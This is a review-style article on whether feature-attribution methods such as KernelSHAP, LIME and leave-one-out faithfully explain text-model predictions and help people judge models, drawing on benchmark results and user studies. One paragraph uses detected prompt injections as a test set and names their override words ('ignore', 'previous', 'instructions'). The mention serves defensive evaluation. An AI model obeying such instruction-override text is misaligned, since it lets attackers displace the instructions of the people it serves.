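Delaunay also tried a less artificial test, with 300 synthetic emergency department notes. Each note had one or two sentences that determined how urgent the case was, such as "Blood pressure is 68/40 mmHg with cold, clammy skin." The rest was mostly neutral background. A third of the notes also contained an alarming but medically irrelevant sentence, such as one about a relative insisting that the patient be seen first.

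The explanations came from the smallest model, and Delaunay scored only those for correct answers. The table shows where the top-ranked words were when the model chose among three levels of urgency.

| Method | Top words in the clinical sentences | Top words in the alarming sentence, if there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55% | 16% |
| LIME | 50% | 13% |
| KernelSHAP | 48% | 14% |
| Random ranking | 33% | 26% |

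All three methods beat the random ranking, but KernelSHAP was the worst at finding the clinical sentences. When the model instead answered yes or no to whether the patient needed immediate care, KernelSHAP's share was again about half (49%), compared with 56% for leave-one-out. KernelSHAP put more of its top words in the alarming sentence (19%) than leave-one-out did (12%).

In one example, the note describes a woman who "has been seizing continuously for over five minutes" and has dangerously low blood pressure. The model gave a 96.8% probability that she needed immediate care. Both methods ranked "seizing" first. KernelSHAP ranked "emergency" second, with a value of +0.22, although the word appears only in the opening statement that she "presents to the emergency department". Deleting "emergency" from the full note lowered the probability by just 0.03.

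KernelSHAP's score for "emergency" may still be accurate, because the word could easily raise the probability a lot when most of the note is missing. But a doctor checking this decision would learn more from the leave-one-out score of 0.03.

This test is also weaker evidence than the one with code words. Delaunay knew which sentences should determine the answer, but not which ones the model used. The smallest model was right about only 64% of the notes, so it may well have relied on words like "emergency". If it did, an accurate explanation would get a lower score for ranking those words highly. The test also counts every word in a clinical sentence as equally correct, including "has" and "been", which a good explanation would not rank highly.

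KernelSHAP did worst on prompt injections, messages that try to make a model ignore its instructions. Delaunay took attacks that one of the models had detected and marked command words such as "ignore", "previous" and "instructions". Only 9% of KernelSHAP's top words were marked, compared with 33% for leave-one-out. Again, nobody had verified that the marked words caused the detection, but with a score this low, a security team has little reason to choose KernelSHAP for finding the commands in an attack.

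On the injections, where the probabilities were close to 1, using log-odds raised KernelSHAP's share from 9% to 23%, but plain leave-one-out still did better. This is some evidence on whether log-odds are better at finding the words that caused a prediction, which the science-fiction review left open. The choice of scale made almost no difference on the code words. KernelSHAP found all of them on the probability scale, and on log-odds it missed only 2% of those under the "both" rule.

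### Removing the top-ranked words

For texts without a planted cause, researchers usually fall back on removal tests. Delaunay measured comprehensiveness by deleting the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the drop in the probability of the model's answer:

comprehensiveness = average of [ p(full text) − p(text without the top words) ]

Sufficiency uses the same percentages but keeps only the top words, so a lower value is better. A deletion curve is a finer version of the first test. The software deletes the words one by one in ranked order and plots the probability after each step. A small area under the curve means the probability fell early. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words in the same order, so a large area is better.

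Delaunay ran these tests with 100 inputs on the smallest model, using both the triage notes and sentence pairs for which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Each test removed words by either deleting them or replacing them with mask tokens. The table shows comprehensiveness for the questions with three possible answers.

| Ranking | Sentence pairs, deletion | Sentence pairs, mask tokens | Triage notes, deletion | Triage notes, mask tokens |
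|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.433 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.056 | 0.111 |

KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out here, although leave-one-out had found more of the clinical sentences in the same triage notes. The results differ partly because deleting up to half of a text favours a method that has measured the model on texts with many words missing, as KernelSHAP has. In the MExGen tests, which removed at most 20% of the tokens, leave-one-out usually beat SHAP's Partition explainer. A developer choosing between methods should therefore check how much text a removal test deletes.

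KernelSHAP's clear lead over LIME on the code words also disappeared. LIME had slightly higher comprehensiveness with deletion, while KernelSHAP had the smaller area under the deletion curve on both sets of texts (0.197 against 0.238 for sentence pairs). Ordinary texts may contain fewer cases in which any one of several words is enough to produce the prediction.

On the triage notes, KernelSHAP's sufficiency was −0.065, which means the model was, on average, more confident in its answer when given only the top-ranked words than when given the full note. The background sentences may dilute the evidence, as Delaunay suggests. But a few isolated clinical words aren't a normal note, so the model's confidence on them is weak evidence of how it processes one.

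Replacing words with mask tokens instead of deleting them lowered the comprehensiveness of every explanation method, which Delaunay takes as a sign that the models handle deletion better. The models come from a family trained to predict the next token, and that training doesn't normally include mask tokens. The random ranking supports this explanation, because masking randomly chosen words in the sentence pairs lowered the probability by 0.297, compared with 0.195 for deleting them. The masks therefore seem to disturb the model. KernelSHAP's lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.463 with deletion to 0.287 with masks.

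Bastings and colleagues found the opposite for their BERT and LSTM classifiers. LIME recovered fewer planted tokens, on average, when it deleted words than when it replaced them. A token that stands for unknown words usually worked better as a replacement than BERT's own mask token, perhaps because it had appeared when the classifiers were trained on the task. Their comparison is more reliable than Delaunay's because the correct answer stayed the same whatever replaced the missing words. In Delaunay's comparison, changing the replacement changed the test as well as the scores. The safest choice is to match the replacement to the model and test it on planted words first.

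The choice between whole words and tokens mattered much less. When Delaunay scored tokens instead of words, comprehensiveness changed by less than 0.03 for every explanation method.

### Sample size and computing time

Delaunay used 512 coalitions per explanation and compared the results for ten inputs with a run that used 1,024. KernelSHAP's rankings correlated with those from the larger run at 0.84 for questions with three answers and 0.81 for yes-or-no questions. With 128 coalitions, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.63. About one in six of the words in the top fifth still changed between 512 and 1,024 coalitions.

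These figures look much better than those from the 2023 study of random seeds, in which 2,000 samples gave a correlation of only 0.37 on Yelp reviews, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 2023 study compared runs of equal size with different seeds, whereas Delaunay compared a run with a larger one that had errors of its own. Delaunay also used paired sampling and short inputs. The note about the woman with seizures has 55 words, and the messages in the prompt-injection test had between 8 and 45. In the 2023 study, rankings generally became less stable as texts got longer, so 512 coalitions could be far too few for a long document.

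The 512 coalitions took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models. An ordinary language model that had to write out its answer took 4 to 41 minutes, depending on how much it wrote. Reading the probabilities of that model's first token instead cut the time to about 15 seconds. Much of the saving therefore comes from not generating text, and a developer can get that part of the saving with an ordinary model if the service provides token probabilities.

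The shortest times may be too low. The fastest model handled at most 40 requests per second, and reusing stored answers avoided up to 45% of the runs. With both at their maximum, 512 coalitions would take about seven seconds, unless the model processed shortened notes faster than complete ones. The largest decision model took almost two seconds per question, so 512 runs in a row would take about 17 minutes. A dashboard could compute explanations on request with a small decision model, but would still have to compute them in advance with the largest.

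### Measured effects inside GPT-2

Researchers can also find causes by changing something inside a model and measuring the result. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small and short film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. This second network represents GPT-2's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

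Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to predict a review's sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. They then increased 116 features that were active often enough to test, one at a time, inside GPT-2 and measured how much each increase changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

| Classifier that SHAP explained | Correlation between size of score and size of effect | Correlation between signed score and signed effect |
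|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The correlations for size are weak but statistically significant, while those for direction are not significant. In a check with ten random draws of 20 features each, no result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP correlated more strongly with two gradient-based methods (0.42 and 0.62) than with the measured effects. So if several explanation methods agree, a developer can't conclude from this that they are right.

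However, SHAP explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. The classifier may use a feature that correlates with positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". In that case, even a perfect explanation of the classifier would disagree with the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the scores show what affects GPT-2's output. The low correlations are good evidence against using the scores for that purpose, but they don't show how much of the error comes from SHAP.

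The failure on direction may also come from averaging. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × ( average activity in the test reviews − average activity in the background reviews )

Both sets of reviews came from the same collection, so the difference in brackets and its sign are largely due to chance. The classifier's weights don't have this problem and had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual reviews also predicted direction better than the averages did, although their mean correlation was only 0.14 among the features active in a review.

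Xie and Al-Moubayed then used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. They either added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They measured SHAP's performance with AUROC, the probability that it scores a feature changed by the edit above an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for added sentiment and 0.52 for deleted sentiment.

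GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs with deletions, so a lack of effect on the model doesn't explain the result for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect. The position of the edits may also matter, because SHAP scored the features at the last token of the sentence. The added clause always came at the end, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. A fairer comparison would add and delete the same word in the same place.

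## Whether feature scores help people judge a model

Even if a dashboard highlights the words that caused a prediction, its user may draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers have measured whether people like an explanation and whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour, find its faults or make better decisions. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the others. With the imagined classifier that treats the director's name "Marlow" as praise, one user may enjoy the coloured reviews without noticing the name. Another may notice it and correctly predict that replacing it would change the label, but then become so suspicious that they reject the classifier's correct labels too.

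### How data scientists read SHAP displays

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether such displays helped data scientists find faults. They interviewed six people about common problems in their work, built those problems into a dataset, watched 11 others explore it and then surveyed 197. The tabular data came from the 1994 US census, and a model used features such as age, education and working hours to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used either the SHAP library or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate function for each feature, so users can plot each feature's effect.

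For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as software might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one spotted a job category that appeared under several names. Across the four faults, participants noticed a problem in 11 of 44 possible cases, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. The study had no group without a display, so it can't show whether the displays helped or hindered the participants.

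One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the dataset and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same faulty data, so it couldn't reveal the fault. SHAP had described the model accurately, because the model did respond to the age of 38, but the participant took that description as evidence that the model was sound.

In the survey, only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis of a local explanation meant, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the labels or the model's predictions. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users, but SHAP users made more mistakes when reading values off the displays and reported more mental effort. A text dashboard may be easier because people can see a coloured word without reading an axis, but they could still misunderstand what the colour measures.

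Kaur and colleagues showed about half of those surveyed charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so people didn't trust every chart equally. But they didn't rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable, or the model as significantly less ready for use. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Those with more machine-learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

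### Highlighted reviews and wrong recommendations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how well people made decisions about text. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. A language model recommended an answer each time. The researchers chose the texts so that the model was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition.

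The study didn't test SHAP. The highlights in the reviews came either from LIME or from one of the researchers, who picked out convincing phrases by hand. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments. LIME highlights look much like SHAP highlights, so people would probably respond to both similarly, but the two methods can highlight different words.

Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. Comparing these groups separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The results for beer reviews were:

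| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People who saw the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME highlights for the recommended label | 88% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but the highlights did not improve their results further. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their results, the true effect of the highlights is probably between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about half a point. The study was therefore large enough to detect a substantial benefit on beer reviews. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, and hand-chosen highlights did no better than LIME's.

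These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its recommendation in both cases. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called over-reliance. The model classified 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and eight incorrectly, so a loss of about five points of accuracy on the eight cancels out a one-point gain on the 42.

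The book reviews were an exception. Highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these mistakes and learned to rely on the model less.

They also tested a display that added evidence for the opposite label when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Even so, 70% of the beer-review participants who saw this display with hand-picked highlights called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation.

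The highlights may have failed because the task left them little to add. People can usually tell from a beer review whether the writer liked the beer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed this experiment to measure how much useful information the explanations contained beyond what people already used. It found almost none for most types of explanation, but a moderate amount in a study where people had to spot deceptive texts.

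People are poor at spotting deception, so explanations could help more with this task. In a study of deceptive reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, people were right 51% of the time on their own, about the same as guessing, and 75% of the time with the model's help. But the model alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

### What the FeatureSHAP ratings measure

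Asking people for ratings is easier than testing their decisions, and studies of generated text often rely on ratings, as in MExGen's human evaluation. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings to evaluate FeatureSHAP, a method for explaining a model's output on two common programming tasks, generating code from a description and summarising existing code. FeatureSHAP scores meaningful chunks, such as a requirement in the description or a statement in the code, instead of single tokens. Its value function is the similarity between the model's new output and the original.

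In an automated test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP assigned the added sentence 1% to 5% of the credit on average, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. This is a weak test because leave-one-out would assign the sentence exactly zero in every case selected this way.

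The human evaluation had 37 participants from the researchers' academic network. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight master's students and seven worked in industry. Each person rated six examples, three for each task, after seeing the input, the model's output and the scores, shown as percentages and shades of green. On both tasks, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for faithfulness and for usefulness, although the median for faithfulness fell to 3 on one code-generation example.

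To measure faithfulness, the survey had participants judge whether the most intensely highlighted parts mattered most to the model's output. As with MExGen, participants could only compare the highlights with their own view of what was important, so their answers measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Participants can give a low rating to a display that is faithful to the model. For example, a Python function called "create_instance" requests a new computer from a cloud service and waits until it is ready. The model's summary mentions both steps, and FeatureSHAP gave 45.53% of the credit to the line with the function's name. Suppose the model had written the whole summary from that name and a guess about what such functions usually do. A faithful display would then leave the waiting step uncoloured, and a participant who considered that step important would rate it lower than a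 display that wrongly highlighted the step.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on people's perceptions and can't claim that the scores match the model's internal process. They still say in their abstract that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. They asked survey participants whether the highlights would help them accept, modify or reject an output, but they didn't check whether participants made better choices, and they had no comparison group without highlights. One participant worried about relying on the highlights too much: "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well".

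Ratings also depend on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a leave-one-out method, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. When the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. Participants seem to have preferred text to charts, so their ratings don't show which method gives better scores.

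### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Much of the recent research with professional users comes from medicine, and there is little controlled evidence on whether SHAP scores help people make decisions about text. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians each assessed ten real lung cancer cases. They predicted whether the disease would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, about 16 more correct answers out of 200.

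This is a good result for the tool as a whole, but the physicians received the prediction and the scores together, so the prediction alone might have produced all of the improvement. They also saw each case twice. They identified 87% of controlled cases, up from 72%, but became slightly worse at identifying the others, so at least part of the change may have come from answering "yes" more often.

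*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of a prediction from that of an explanation by having people answer on their own, then after seeing the prediction, and again after seeing the explanation. Accuracy rose substantially after the prediction, to 49.8%, but did not improve further after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

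In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model followed its predictions more often than people who saw only the predictions, but were no more accurate. They were also worse at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The paper cites an earlier meta-analysis, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

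Explanations sometimes help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared how well 76 dermatologists performed when they saw only a model's predictions and when they also saw explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. The improvement was statistically significant, and the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. However, only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations were for images and didn't use SHAP. DHInsights (2026), a health technology publication, reports on another study of skin images in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, so the benefit isn't reliable even within this field.

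Clinicians often say they want feature scores. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient's condition will get worse. Feature scores, computed with Integrated Gradients rather than SHAP, increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it the most. But the model had flagged all five patients in the cases as high-risk, and an expert agreed each time, so the study couldn't test whether the scores would have increased trust just as much when the model was wrong.

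In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), clinicians who treat heart disease valued SHAP as a quick overview of a patient's risk. For difficult decisions, several also wanted counterfactual explanations, which show how a patient's data would have to change to alter the prediction. Using both is sensible, because SHAP scores can't reliably answer what-if questions.

### A test for a text dashboard

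A fair test of a text dashboard needs a task in which people could learn something from the scores that they can't easily see for themselves. For example, researchers could test a classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They could invent a hotel, the Larkfield, and add its name to some of the training reviews labelled genuine. They would then check that the classifier had learned to treat the name as a sign of a genuine review, much as Bastings and colleagues checked their planted shortcuts.

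Each participant reads 48 new reviews, each with the classifier's label and probability, and decides whether to accept each label. The classifier labels 32 correctly and 16 incorrectly. Eight of the errors are fake reviews labelled genuine because they mention the Larkfield. To confirm that the name causes these errors, the researchers replace it with several other hotel names and keep a review only if its label changes to "fake" each time. Eight of the correctly labelled reviews also mention the Larkfield, so the name alone doesn't reveal an error.

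The researchers randomly assign participants to three groups:

| Group | What participants see besides the review, label and probability |
|---|---|
| No scores | Nothing |
| SHAP | The dashboard's usual highlights and chart |
| Random highlights | The same scores, shuffled among the words of the review |

Shuffling the scores keeps their total, the number of coloured words and the strength of the colours the same. Kaur and colleagues used a similar control when they rearranged the feature names. The dashboard passes only if the SHAP group does better than both the group without scores and the group with random highlights. If the SHAP group beats only the group without scores, the benefit may come from reading more carefully when a text is coloured. If it beats only the group with random highlights, those highlights may have misled people.

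*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Shapley explanations in which every participant works both with and without explanations. This design needs fewer people because each person's results can be compared across conditions. It wouldn't suit a test of whether people find planted errors, because someone who discovered the Larkfield shortcut with SHAP would remember it when working without the scores.

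The researchers should report how often people accept correct labels and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall accuracy can be misleading. The following results are invented:

| Possible result | Accept correct labels | Accept wrong labels | Difference | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 63.3% |
| Scores that only increase trust | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 66.7% |
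| Scores that help people spot errors | 75% | 35% | 40 points | 71.7% |

In the second row, accuracy improves because people accept more labels, both correct and wrong, and most labels are correct. They are no better at telling the two apart, since the difference between the two acceptance rates stays at 20 points.

After the 48 reviews, participants describe any faults they have noticed in the classifier. They then predict, without seeing any scores, how it will label new pairs of reviews that differ only in the hotel's name. They rate the display last, so that the rating doesn't influence their other answers. The test therefore separately measures participants' decisions, the faults they notice, their predictions and how much they like the display. Participants don't learn the true labels until the end, because they could otherwise learn about the shortcut from feedback rather than from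 the scores.

The number of participants needed depends on how much individuals differ. If the share of Larkfield errors that people catch has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 100 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. A fourth group that saw only the reviews would show how much the predictions themselves help or hurt.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check how often the dashboard highlights "Larkfield" in the eight planted errors. If it rarely highlights the name, the explainer has failed and there is little point in testing people. If it usually highlights the name and people still accept the wrong labels, the problem lies in how the dashboard presents the scores or how people interpret them. The researchers could then repeat the test with a harder fault, such as two hotel names that affect the prediction only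 when they appear together. A dashboard that exposes a single suspicious name may not help people discover a combination.
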